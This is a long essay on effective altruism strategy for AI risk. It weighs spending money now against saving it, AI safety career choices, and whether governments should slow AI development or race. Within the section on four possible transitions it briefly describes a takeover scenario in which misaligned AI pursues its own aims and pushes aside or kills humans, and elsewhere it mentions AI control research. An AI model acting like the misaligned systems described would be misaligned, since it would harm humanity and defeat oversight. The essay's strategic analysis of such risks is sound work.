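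It is hard to choose which effects to set aside. A malaria net clearly helps the child who sleeps under it, but it may also help some people in the distant future and harm others. If we group effects by person, any clear effect on one of those future people would count too, even though nobody can add up the effects on all of them. Grouping effects by date could lead to different advice.

Looking a few decades ahead also helps less with AI than with malaria. If the short timelines are right, machines more capable than any human will arrive within those decades, and there is no precedent for that. Shaping the aims of a superhuman AI lacks the fairly predictable effects that securing a hospital's computers has over the same period. Still, whether a particular safety measure is likely to protect the eight billion people already alive is a narrower question than whether it improves the whole future.

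A few readers have already changed their plans. In the same discussion as *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, one wrote that without DiGiovanni's series they would have been much more likely to work on AI safety. They work instead on animal welfare, which they already cared about. The argument can explain why they felt free to pass over AI safety, but not why they chose animal welfare, because the effects of that work on the whole future are just as unclear.

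## Should money be spent now or kept for later?

Someone who doubts their own judgement about AI can invest their money and let people who will know more decide later how to use it. The money will probably grow in the meantime. MacAskill calculates that at 5% a year after inflation, a sum becomes about 17,000 times as large in 200 years. If it also grew one percentage point faster than the world economy over that time, its share of that economy would be seven times as large.

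A longtermist loses very little by waiting, because a civilisation that might last for billions of years would still have almost all of its future ahead of it. MacAskill therefore thinks that altruists should generally invest, unless the present is so influential that spending the money now does more good than spending the much larger sum later. He thinks they should eventually spend it, because knowledge will come to improve more slowly and each generation that waits has less of the future left to influence.

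The economist Philip Trammell expects saving to keep its advantage because most people are impatient. In Wiblin, Lempel and Harris's *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'…* (2020), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he gives the example of a hundred-year lease, which costs about 90% as much as buying the land. Someone who buys the land and sells such a lease therefore pays only about 10% of the price to have the land after the first century. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), Trammell concludes that patient donors should usually invest most of their resources.

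Bouchard (2025) points out in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that people who receive cash today could invest it themselves and earn the same return. This is a fair objection to saving money to give as cash transfers later. It matters less for AI safety, where donors pay for work whose value depends on its timing.

### Is the present unusually influential?

MacAskill gave two arguments that this century probably isn't pivotal. The first is based on how many people may live after us. If that number is a hundred trillion, and we start by assuming that we are equally likely to be anyone who ever lives, the chance that we are among the million most influential people is one in a hundred million. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence that favoured the idea by a factor of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides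 a factor of about three, and the case that AI will be the decisive event rests on informal arguments.

He also thinks people easily overrate the importance of their own time. Li Si, a philosopher of China's Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to conquer the feudal lords at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

The second argument extrapolates from past improvements in knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 might have believed that witches could summon storms, and knew nothing about most of the dangers that could end humanity. We would rather this person had saved their money for us than spent it on their own priorities. MacAskill thinks the same is true, to a lesser degree, of donors in 1920 and 1970. If knowledge keeps improving, people in 2100 should wish that we had saved our money for them.

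Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the first argument takes humanity's survival for granted. Many people think this century is decisive precisely because humanity might not survive it. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive are the last, our starting chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 0.1 × 1 million ÷ 7.7 billion, or about one in 77,000. To raise that to one in ten, evidence would have to favour the idea by a factor of about 8,500 rather than ten million.

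Mogensen objects to the second argument because MacAskill never makes clear what counts as spending and what counts as investing. MacAskill treats time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to treat changing a society's values as direct spending. A grant to train alignment researchers could be either. The trend may also be irrelevant to the choice. If the good people could do by spending had risen since 1600, but had always equalled the good they could do by investing, history would give us no reason to prefer one to the other.

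Mogensen seems right on both points, but neither shows that donors should spend now. To justify spending now, a donor only needs to do more good with the money than whoever would otherwise receive it later, even if the donor isn't among the most influential people who will ever live.

MacAskill's view has since changed considerably. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had been informally comparing forecasts that assume the present is probably ordinary and broad trends will continue with forecasts based on a close look at how a particular development works. The second kind had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He also argued that the next five to ten years are special because AI investment is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

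He wished he had kept a more formal record, and said that superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, generally don't share his view. His examples are also about what would happen, not whether a donor could usefully change it, so they are better evidence that AI will matter soon than that spending money on it now will do unusual good.

### How Trammell's model works

In Trammell's model, how much good a donor does at any date depends on how much they spend, how quickly extra spending becomes less useful, and how good the opportunities are at that date. MacAskill calls this last factor influentialness. The model also includes a yearly risk that the money will be lost, that its trustees will abandon the donor's aims, or that a catastrophe will make it useless.

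Suppose a foundation has $100 million to divide between this year and ten years from now. Assume the good it does at each date is proportional to the square root of its spending, so four times the money does twice the good. At 5% a year, each saved dollar grows to $1.63. If the opportunities are equally good at both dates, the foundation should spend about 38% now and save the rest. If today's opportunities are twice as good, it should spend about 71% now.

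This leaves out the chance that the opportunity to influence events will disappear. If that risk is 10% a year, the chance that the opportunity still exists after ten years is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. A saved dollar is then worth 0.35 × $1.63, or about 57 cents. Spending now does more good unless the donor learns enough by waiting to do about 76% more good with each dollar, an improvement of nearly 6% a year. Even so, the foundation in the example should save about 17% of its money, because the first few million dollars it spent in ten years would do more good than the last few million it could spend today.

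At a 5% return, the two choices break even when the yearly risk is about 4.8%. The table converts some possible closing dates into yearly risks, assuming the risk is the same every year.

| Time by which the opportunity has even odds of closing | Yearly risk | Expected value after ten years of $1 saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | $0.05 |
| 6.6 years | 10% | $0.57 |
| 14 years | 4.8% | $1.00 |
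| 24 years | 2.8% | $1.22 |

Two people can agree that AI makes this century pivotal and still disagree about whether to spend their money now or save it. A donor who expects AI to take control of events from humans by about 2028 should clearly spend now, while one who expects this around 2050 could reasonably save.

A danger that nobody can reduce is only a weak reason to spend sooner. Trammell and Wiblin discussed a 1% yearly chance of deadly rays from space, which would be much like earning one percentage point less on the money. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that if transformative AI is coming soon, donors have an important and brief opportunity to spend. If it is more than about ten years away, he thought it was again unclear whether to spend now or wait.

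### Build first, specialise later

People have to decide when to spend their time as well as their money. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that work on a specific danger is usually worth more when the danger is close, because people see distant dangers poorly. A researcher might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe and then find that another kind mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

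Other work is worth more if people do it early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less by turning sooner, and a person who learns a skill at 25 can use it for longer than someone who learns it at 45. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Research that must be done in stages may also need an early start, although he was least sure about this. He guessed that specific research in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, whereas work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much.

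These guesses depended on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. By the same reasoning, anyone who now expects such AI in 2027 should already have switched to targeted work. The two kinds of work are also hard to separate. One commenter replied in 2014 that the way to attract researchers is to do interesting research, since talking about doing it attracts people who like to talk about it. Ord had similarly allowed for early research that helps a field grow.

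The Effective Altruism Forum promoted the essay again in January 2026 and asked readers whether the movement should have put more into growth and less into research over the past decade. One commenter thought so, because the movement still lacked the talent and power needed to tackle big problems. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that slow investments, such as building up a field, still have considerable value because transformative AI may arrive much later than in the shortest forecasts.

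### How fast should AI safety money go?

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influencing how companies develop AI, or save. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives, and preparedness determines the chance that things go well.

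The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))), where S is preparedness, S₀ is the level that gives a 50% chance, and l sets the curve's steepness. If l is 1 and S₀ is 5, raising preparedness from 0 to 1 adds about one percentage point to the chance of success, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds 23. A funder near the bottom of the curve may therefore do best to save until it can afford to reach the steep part, provided AGI doesn't arrive first.

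Cook and Corlouer assume that the funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5% over the next decade. They assume that doubling a year's research spending produces 1.23 times as much progress, and that influence loses half its value in about three years. They also discount success by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might come first. The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

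| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

If the problem is hard, the best spending rate is highest when AGI is near and lowest when it is far away, because a funder with plenty of time can save for the steep part of the curve. All nine rates are higher than what funders were spending, which Cook and Corlouer estimate was no more than 3% a year. They also estimate that the best schedule would usually do 5–15% better than spending only what the money earns.

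The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook, who supplied the estimates, reports spending at least five minutes on each, and sometimes only five. It leaves out safety research that other people pay for and assumes the funder's spending can't delay AGI. The 20% growth rate includes money from new donors, so a dollar that one donor saves won't grow nearly that fast. Growth in other people's giving is a reason for an ordinary donor to spend sooner, because others will be able to pay for later work.

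The starting sum also shows the risk of saving. More than half the wealth behind the estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the month after Cook and Corlouer published.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* presents a rival model with a much lower spending rate. Under this model, a funder should invest everything while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, then spend about 3% a year once AGI is expected within a few decades. The model also assigns value to money left over after AGI arrives, which makes saving more attractive. Donors who want to buy only safety should probably give more weight to Cook and Corlouer's result, even if they don't trust its exact percentages.

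Expecting AGI too late may be a worse mistake for a funder than expecting it too early. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) extends the model to a funder who is almost certain about when AGI will arrive, but wrong. A funder who wrongly expects medium timelines can do 40% better by switching to the plan for short ones, while one who makes the opposite mistake gains only 20% by correcting it. On these figures, a donor who can't decide between the two forecasts should lean towards spending early.

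### Waiting for AI to make money go further

AI might make saving more worthwhile. Trammell suggests that it could raise investment returns, help people use money better, and make it easier to keep a fund secure and faithful to its founder's aims. But it could also make everyone so rich that later donors have few problems left to solve.

The largest gain from waiting might come from cheaper research. Suppose $100 buys one unit of safety research today, and in five years AI workers can do the same research for $10. Invested at 5% a year, the $100 will have grown to about $128, enough to buy nearly 13 units. Waiting would then be worthwhile even with only an 8% chance that the research would come in time.

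The calculation assumes that a donor could spend the money well at that moment. But companies could use the same cheap workers to build more powerful AI, perhaps leaving only months for safety research. Someone would also have to choose the research questions and judge the answers, so donors may need to pay people now to learn how. And some decisions can't be postponed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that rapid progress could force people to make consequential choices in quick succession, many of them hard to reverse. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people could leave many, but not all, of the resulting problems to a well-aligned superintelligence.

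A donor could also save by buying shares in leading AI companies. These would probably do best if powerful AI came soon, which is when the donor would most want the money. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) notes that the shares are riskier if AI takes longer, because progress might stall or other companies might take the lead. Owning the shares also gives the donor a financial interest in companies they may need to criticise.

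### What is scarce now?

Donors had no easy way to use their money when Karnofsky finished his 2021 series. They now have more options, including many of his 39 projects. More money is also available. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $243.5 million to reduce risks from AI between August 2015 and late 2022, which Cook and Corlouer guessed was two thirds of all such spending. Much larger sums may follow. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth.

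Forethought, a research group where MacAskill works, thinks that what is scarce now depends on how soon AI can do all AI research. If that happens by the end of 2027, capable people will be scarcer than money. The AI safety community will be fairly rich, but it probably won't spend most of its money well by then, because setting up organisations and training researchers takes time. If it happens in 2035, donors can expand the field gradually and may be able to hire AI workers in large numbers.

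Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027, partly because a few people would be less likely to seize power. At the upper end of that range, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline does as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately might achieve the larger cut on the 2027 timeline, so they should focus on it. Funders probably couldn't achieve that cut, so their money may do more good if AI takes longer.

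These comparisons don't account for how likely each date is. If a grant would do 1.5 times as much good on the later timeline, but the donor thinks the earlier one is twice as likely, they should still prepare for the earlier one. A donor preparing for 2035 who wants capable organisations to exist by then also has to start paying for them years earlier, rather than keeping the money until 2035.

The Anthropic pledges could make small donations more useful now than later. Suppose total spending on AI safety quadruples in five years, and the good it does is again proportional to its square root. An extra dollar will then do half as much good as it does today. A dollar saved at 5% a year will have grown to $1.28 by then, but it will do only about 64% of the good it could do now, even if there is no risk of the opportunity closing.

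The founders might instead support other causes or take decades to give the money away, and their shares could lose value. A small donor can accept that risk, since the field won't fail because one person gave $5,000 too early. A foundation that funds much of the field has to be more careful. If it spends nearly everything by 2028 and transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2040, the organisations it created may have to close long before they can do the work they were meant to do.

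## Should people change careers, and to what?

Most people have more working time to give than money. The careers charity 80,000 Hours is named after the length of a typical career, 40 years at 2,000 hours a year. Its co-founder Ben Todd argues in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that even a small improvement in a career does more good than cycling to work, turning off the lights and similar habits combined. Karnofsky agrees that a full-time job is the biggest opportunity to do good, because people are generally far better at their jobs than at anything else.

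The choice between direct work and donating is closer. Someone who gives away 10% of an ordinary salary pays for about a tenth of another person's working year. Someone who takes the job supplies the whole year, but the employer would probably have hired somebody else. If the next candidate would have done the work 90% as well, the person who takes the job also adds only a tenth of a year's work, plus whatever good the other candidate does instead. Direct work is therefore much better than donating only where employers can't find enough good people. Some employers do have this shortage. Todd says METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had 20 useful projects in mind but only enough staff for two or three.

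In 2023 Karnofsky saw few obvious places to donate. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that donation opportunities were probably better than ever, partly because some organisations would rather not depend on Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to him and therefore to Anthropic. His interviewer, Wiblin, guessed that taking a direct job is still better than donating for most people who can get one.

### The 2023 job list

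Karnofsky's fullest career advice is in Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, which he expected to date quickly.

| Job | The work | Who it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and engineering | Making AI systems safer, or finding out how dangerous they could become | People with technical ability, even without a background in AI |
| Information security | Stopping thieves from taking powerful models | Security experts, or people willing to start in junior security jobs |
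| Other roles at AI companies | Everything else the company needs, much of it not technical | Generalists who think this company's success would be good for the world |
| Government and think tanks | Advising officials, or studying AI in other countries | Generalists who can wait a long time for results |
| Politics | Campaigning and polling for sensible candidates | Generalists with a clear view of which politicians to help |
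| Forecasting | Estimating when AI will become dangerous and which research will succeed | People with a strong record of predictions, who can do it part-time |
| Support roles | Helping others learn about the issues and find useful jobs | Generalists |

He thought one more good person in security might help as much as one more in alignment. Security is also easier to enter, because newcomers can learn from the many security professionals who don't work on AI. Safety research takes a lot of talent but not necessarily years of experience, and he had seen physicists switch and succeed extremely quickly.

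Todd's shorter list from 2026 has technical research, government, communications and running organisations. Communications matters more than it did in 2023 because so much now depends on governments, and Todd thinks few people in Washington know even the basic evidence on how fast AI is improving. Founders matter less than they used to. Karnofsky said in 2025 that five years earlier funders had mostly wanted people who could start an organisation, but that most people should now find a good one and apply.

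### Criticism, fit and effort

Karnofsky warns that whatever job people choose, someone will almost certainly call it useless or harmful. People who favour caution and people who favour competition tend to see each other's work as harmful. Some researchers think that only a conceptual breakthrough can make AI safe and all other work is a distraction, while others think searching for that breakthrough is a waste of time. If every job attracts such criticism, hearing it is a poor reason to quit. But people can also use this reasoning as an excuse to ignore a good objection, so Karnofsky suggests that researchers set aside a day every few months to ask how their work is supposed to help.

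He would rather people build their skills outside AI than rush into a job that suits them poorly. In the 2025 interview he went further, saying that when several jobs all look valuable, estimates of their impact are too noisy to tell them apart, so people should pick the one where they would thrive. That seems right for choosing between two safety teams, but it helps less in deciding whether a job does harm, because a person can thrive in a job that makes AI more dangerous.

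He also thinks that working around the clock because the stakes are so high is a very bad idea. He has seen people try it, and believes it endangers their mental health, open-mindedness and judgement. He advises finding a good job and working about as hard as one would at any other.

Arithmetic supports him when a project could do either good or harm. If a project has a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is 2% of what is at stake. Working 60 hours a week instead of 40 raises that to 3%, if the extra hours are as good as the rest. Keeping normal hours but choosing projects well enough to raise the chance of doing good to 52% raises the expected value to 4%. If exhaustion lowers that chance to 50%, the expected value is zero regardless of hours worked.

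### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

The careers charity 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to put nearly all its new effort into AI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while also advising on many others. Its announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, explains that its staff now found AGI by 2030 plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier, and wanted to help people influence AI before laws and norms were settled. The charity also lacked the staff to cover AI well alongside everything else. It would keep its old articles online and still list some other jobs, but would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI.

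Some objections came from people who share 80,000 Hours' concern about AI. In the comments on its announcement, one person who works on AI full-time said it was too uncertain which problem matters most for a central organisation to choose only one. They cited a survey in which about 30% of people in effective altruism said they wouldn't have got involved if the movement had neglected their top cause. They also argued that putting AI risk first probably requires longtermism. Others replied that nobody needs longtermism to fear that AI will kill their children. But the objector had already granted that the danger matters to people alive now. The dispute was over whether one more person or pound does more good when spent on AI risk than on fighting factory farming or malaria.

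Another commenter wanted the charity to keep its broad service and launch the AI work under a new name. They wrote that even if transformative AI were five years away, the world would need specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, including those who doubt the short timelines. 80,000 Hours answered that it had considered a separate website and might still create one, but its existing site didn't convey how urgent its staff thought AI was, and fixing that would take much of their time.

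A commenter, untanglerfish, asked the charity to commit to broadening again if AI investment fell below a stated level, or if models failed a stated test by 2030. The charity said only that it would look for signs that the plan was going wrong, and that it would need fairly strong reasons to change course. Publishing conditions like these would have been better, because after five years of hiring AI specialists and attracting readers who care about AI, the charity will find it hard to conclude that it should do something else.

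Critics also said that the charity had given up comparing causes, which had been its main service. Koehler, who works there, replied that people and organisations trying to do good have always needed a nearer goal to aim at. This is a fair defence of the charity's choice, but undecided readers lose something when nobody updates the information on other causes.

The change has been less complete than some feared. In May 2026 the charity released a rewritten edition of its career book, and Todd listed engineered pandemics among its top three problems, alongside loss of control over AI and concentration of power. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, updated that September, still links to advice on factory farming, global health and climate change.

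Karnofsky thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on, but not by orders of magnitude, because it is so easy to do harm when working on it. He told 80,000 Hours that if he had an incredible opportunity to help farm animals or the global poor, he wouldn't drop it for mediocre AI work that he disliked. He recalled people saying it was crazy to build GiveWell when AI was coming, but he thinks GiveWell's success later helped AI safety. He is less sympathetic to other bets on the distant future, such as research that will produce no results for 50 years. He thinks people willing to accept that much uncertainty should work on AI.

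### Train first or start now?

Todd advises people to compare jobs partly by "career capital" (the skills, connections and credentials they would gain) and partly by how much they would learn about which work suits them. Both matter less if there is little time left to use them.

On the podcast, Todd estimated that a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in four or five years, so even a person with a five-year horizon should do it. This is slightly too optimistic, because the training takes a year of work and adds a fifth of a year's work each year afterwards, so the person breaks even six years after starting. The table counts a year of untrained work as one unit and assumes that all useful work stops when transformative AI arrives. Its gains from training are invented, apart from Todd's 20%.

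| Plan | AI in 3 years | AI in 10 years | AI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at once | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Train for 1 year, then do 20% more | 2.4 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| Train for 5 years, then do 80% more | 0 | 9 | 45 |

The best plan is different for each date, and nobody knows which date is right. Suppose someone gives the three dates probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The expected totals are then 10.5 for starting at once, 11.4 for one year of training and 11.7 for five. Five years of training comes out slightly ahead because the 30-year case contains so many more years of work, even though this person thinks AI will most likely arrive before they finish training.

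That calculation assumes a year's work is worth the same in every case. It might be worth much more if AI is close, since fewer people would have time to help. If starting at once would do the same total good whichever date is right, then starting at once scores 1 in every column, one year of training scores 0.8, 1.08 and 1.16, and five years scores 0, 0.9 and 1.5. The averages are 1, 0.96 and 0.57, so on this assumption the same person should start now.

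The most useful work may also come late. Todd defines a person's horizon by when they could do the most good, which might be just before AGI arrives or some years after. He thinks everyone should plan for at least five or ten years. In the three-year case, a year of training would be worthwhile if only the third year mattered, because the person would do 1.2 units that year instead of 1.

Training can also raise the chance of getting a job at all. If an untrained applicant had a 20% chance and a trained one 60%, the three-year figures would become 0.6 for starting at once and 1.44 for training first. It would therefore be very useful to know how many people apply for each post and what share of retrained people find work. In his list, Karnofsky says only that research jobs aren't necessarily easy to get.

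A short trial, such as a few months on a small project, is one way to find out whether the work suits someone, and it costs far less than a degree. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) sums up the advice she received, mostly at a conference in Oxford, as "Do things. Ideally with other people." cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists funded programmes that accept outsiders, several designed for people changing careers. Most don't require a doctorate, but the application windows are short and many open only once or twice a year.

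### Joining a frontier AI company

Even if Karnofsky is right that a careful AI company can reduce risk in ways outsiders can't, it doesn't follow that any particular person should join one. He says that many outside organisations do amazing work, and that his own position is unusual because a nonprofit's great advantage is its neutrality, and nobody would consider him neutral wherever he worked.

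Whether to join an AI company depends partly on the type of work. These companies have some of the strongest alignment teams, access to the newest models and the power to put findings into practice. But Todd points out that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, helped to pioneer AI control, and researchers can study the inner workings of AI on models that anyone can download. In 2023 Karnofsky was wary of company jobs outside safety and security, calling it "a pretty reasonable take" that they can do more harm than good by speeding up dangerous AI. By 2025 he was arguing that helping a good company succeed as a business could be valuable too.

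The value of taking a safety job also depends on who would otherwise do it. Karnofsky has observed that when safety staff leave a company, it replaces them with people who had been making models more capable. Suppose a company would otherwise fill a safety position with one of these engineers, who does the work 70% as well as an outside applicant. By joining, the applicant adds 0.3 of a researcher to safety and lets that engineer go back to building more powerful AI. If the company would have left the position empty, the applicant adds a full researcher to safety without sending an engineer back. Applicants can ask at interview how the company filled its last few safety vacancies.

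Wiblin suggested people who worry about AI should perhaps join the most reckless company they could bear, where a few easy safeguards might make the most difference. Karnofsky thought eight or nine in ten should go to the most responsible company and the rest might try Wiblin's suggestion. If most of the best safety people went to the worst companies, being careful would no longer help a company recruit. He also thinks most people who have tried it came away disappointed. His ratio is a guess, and it favours his own employer. Todd sees the same practical problem, that people who disagree with a company's mission tend to leave within a couple of years.

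Karnofsky's family has a financial stake in Anthropic, which makes all of this harder to judge. In July 2025 Wiblin put the stake at tens and conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the worry about bias totally legitimate. He said he has never cared much about money but doesn't expect anyone to believe that, and that people should check his arguments instead of trusting him. Outsiders can check his argument about recruitment, for example, but not his opinion that safety is Anthropic's top priority, so they should discount that opinion more heavily.

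Ordinary employees who own shares face a smaller version of the same problem. Todd notes that it is convenient to conclude that the most helpful job in the world is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays very well. Todd advises people to have a specific plan for what they will do there, to judge the company by the hard decisions it has made, and to keep friends who will tell them when they are wrong. They can also write down in advance what would make them leave, since standards slip gradually and people come to resemble their colleagues.

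### Leaving one

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on training models there and at OpenAI, and in a public post he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" by moving too fast towards AI that improves itself (Free Press Journal, *Meet Jacob Coxon*, 2026). CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) quotes him comparing AI development to science fiction films such as *The Terminator*.

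In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger was still at Anthropic after Coxon left, although the two seem to agree about the danger.

Both choices could be right, because the two men did different work. Coxon helped make models more capable, so his leaving slightly reduced the work he thought dangerous, at least until Anthropic replaced him. If Hubinger left, the company would lose a leader of its safety research. Todd thinks much of the disagreement about working at AI companies depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who expect one and see no hope in alignment research tend to want an indefinite pause, and think working at a company doesn't help. People who think humanity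 will probably avoid a catastrophe tend to want to improve its chances from inside the companies.

Coxon's resignation probably had more effect by warning the public than by depriving the company of a worker. It reached national television, which few safety papers do. But a person can resign in protest only once, and afterwards knows less each month about what the company is doing. Todd says that almost everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety has now left, and that it would be "pretty scary" if no such people worked at the leading companies. Press coverage also makes leaving look more effective than staying, because employees who talk colleagues out of a dangerous release rarely make the news.

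### Have the switches done any good?

Todd estimates that 1,000 or 2,000 people work full-time on the risk of losing control of AI, while between 100,000 and a million work on making AI more capable. One more person would therefore increase the first group by a much larger proportion. That is a reason to expect the next recruit to matter, but it doesn't show that earlier recruits did.

A little evidence suggests that career advice changes what people do. About 24 people attended the first 80,000 Hours talk, and Todd says that about six eventually changed their lives completely because of the ideas, but he doesn't say what they would have done otherwise. Karnofsky's examples of people who left physics and succeeded quickly have a similar weakness, since he is less likely to have heard of people who retrained and never found a job.

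To find out more, researchers would have to follow people who switched and similar people who didn't, and decide what to count. Jobs and published papers are easy to count but are weak evidence of whether AI became safer. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he has to live with the possibility that his effect will be negative. He still called it "insane" for listeners worried about AI not even to look for a job in the field. The two views are compatible if looking takes little effort and the stakes are as high as he believes. They give much less support for a switch that would require moving to another country, taking a large pay cut or abandoning work that is clearly helping people.

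Wiblin (2026) acknowledges in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that most people can't switch careers. He thinks the public could still affect the outcome more than the AI companies do, because politicians fear being blamed for a disaster that voters had warned them about. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think that AI is advancing dangerously fast, but few people rank it among their main concerns. On this view, people who keep their present jobs can still help, with very little effort, by telling their representatives that AI will decide their vote.

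## Should companies and governments hurry, slow down or do neither?

People who believe AI makes this century pivotal disagree about whether to hurry or slow down. Those who take the caution frame want governments and companies to slow down so that nobody builds transformative AI carelessly, while those who take the competition frame want the right people to hurry so that they build it first. A voter who tells a politician to take AI seriously therefore still has to say what the politician should do.

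### Four ways the transition could go

The argument for caution on Cold Takes depends on a ranking of possible transitions to a world of digital people and very advanced AI. Karnofsky lists four, from worst to best:

1. Misaligned AI. AI systems pursue aims of their own, spread through space, and push humans aside or kill them.
2. Adversarial technological maturity. People can control their AI, but rival countries or coalitions race to expand before the others do. They may go to war, and a single ruler could end up permanently in charge of much of the galaxy.
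3. Negotiation and governance. Countries agree in advance on matters such as how many digital people each may create, what rights those people have, and which region of space they may use.
4. Reflection. Countries cooperate well enough to put off every irreversible step while people decide together what they want the future to be.

Haste makes misaligned AI and hostile rivalry more likely, while negotiation and reflection need time and trust. Under the caution frame, Karnofsky therefore suggests an AI version of Pugwash, the international conference that tries to reduce the risk of war. He also suggests resisting hawkish foreign policy, discouraging governments and investors from investing heavily in AI research, and encouraging companies to think harder before they publish or scale up their work.

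The competition frame focuses on the decisions someone will have to make once AI begins to produce new technologies very quickly. The leading country's government could decide how to regulate these technologies, or use them to entrench its own power. People who take this view might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up companies whose leaders seem wise.

Karnofsky worried that people would overrate competition. Besides finding it exciting and profitable, they tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. They also find it easier to fear a rival country than misaligned AI, which sounds like science fiction. These are reasons to distrust enthusiasm for racing, but they don't show that racing is wrong. A hawk could reply that cautious people are biased too, since it is comforting to believe that a rival will cooperate.

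A person can also favor hurrying at one stage and slowing down at another. Someone who fears misaligned AI, for example, might want one country to hurry now so that it gains a long enough lead to slow down later.

### How hard is alignment?

The two sides disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, rushing makes the worst outcome more likely. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first will probably be able to use it as they like, so who builds it matters more than how quickly they do.

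Suppose a government could slow AI development by a year, which would cut the chance of misaligned AI by a quarter but raise the chance that a hostile rival takes the lead by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that misaligned AI would be a loss of 100 units and the rival taking the lead a loss of 50. Slowing down would then add 5 units of expected loss from the rival. If the chance of misalignment is 40%, slowing down cuts it to 30%, which removes 10 units of expected loss. If the chance is only 4%, slowing down removes 1 unit. If these figures are right, the government should slow down if it puts the chance of misalignment above 20%.

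That threshold depends on how a government ranks the outcomes. If the rival's victory would be as bad as misaligned AI, the threshold rises to 40%. Two governments could therefore agree about alignment and still choose different speeds.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that the rival's AI is misaligned too. If alignment is hard, a careful country gains very little by slowing down if a careless one then overtakes it. Cautious people therefore need either a lead large enough to let them slow down without being overtaken or an agreement with the rival.

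### The case for hurrying

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known recent case for competition in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that superintelligence would follow soon after, giving whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He argued that the United States and its allies had to build superintelligence before the Chinese government did. He thought AI companies' security was too weak to keep spies from stealing their models, and he expected the American government to take charge through a national project.

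Aschenbrenner took misaligned AI seriously but considered the problem solvable. He argued that a large lead would make it easier to solve, because a country can pause at a dangerous moment if it is two years ahead, but probably not if it is only two months ahead.

Current American policy shares his aim but not his method. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The one-page accord includes outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions possible future laws, but President Trump called it only "morally binding". *AI's Brake War* (Open Magazine, 2026) describes Trump's warning that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. David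 Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argues that slowing down would let adversaries catch up.

This policy leaves the companies in charge of security, which Aschenbrenner thought they couldn't handle alone. That is a weakness even if beating China is all that matters, because China could benefit from the research by stealing the models. A government can also lengthen its lead by holding the rival back, for instance by restricting exports of AI chips. People who favour caution can support that too, because a longer lead creates time to slow down.

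### The 2026 campaign to pace AI

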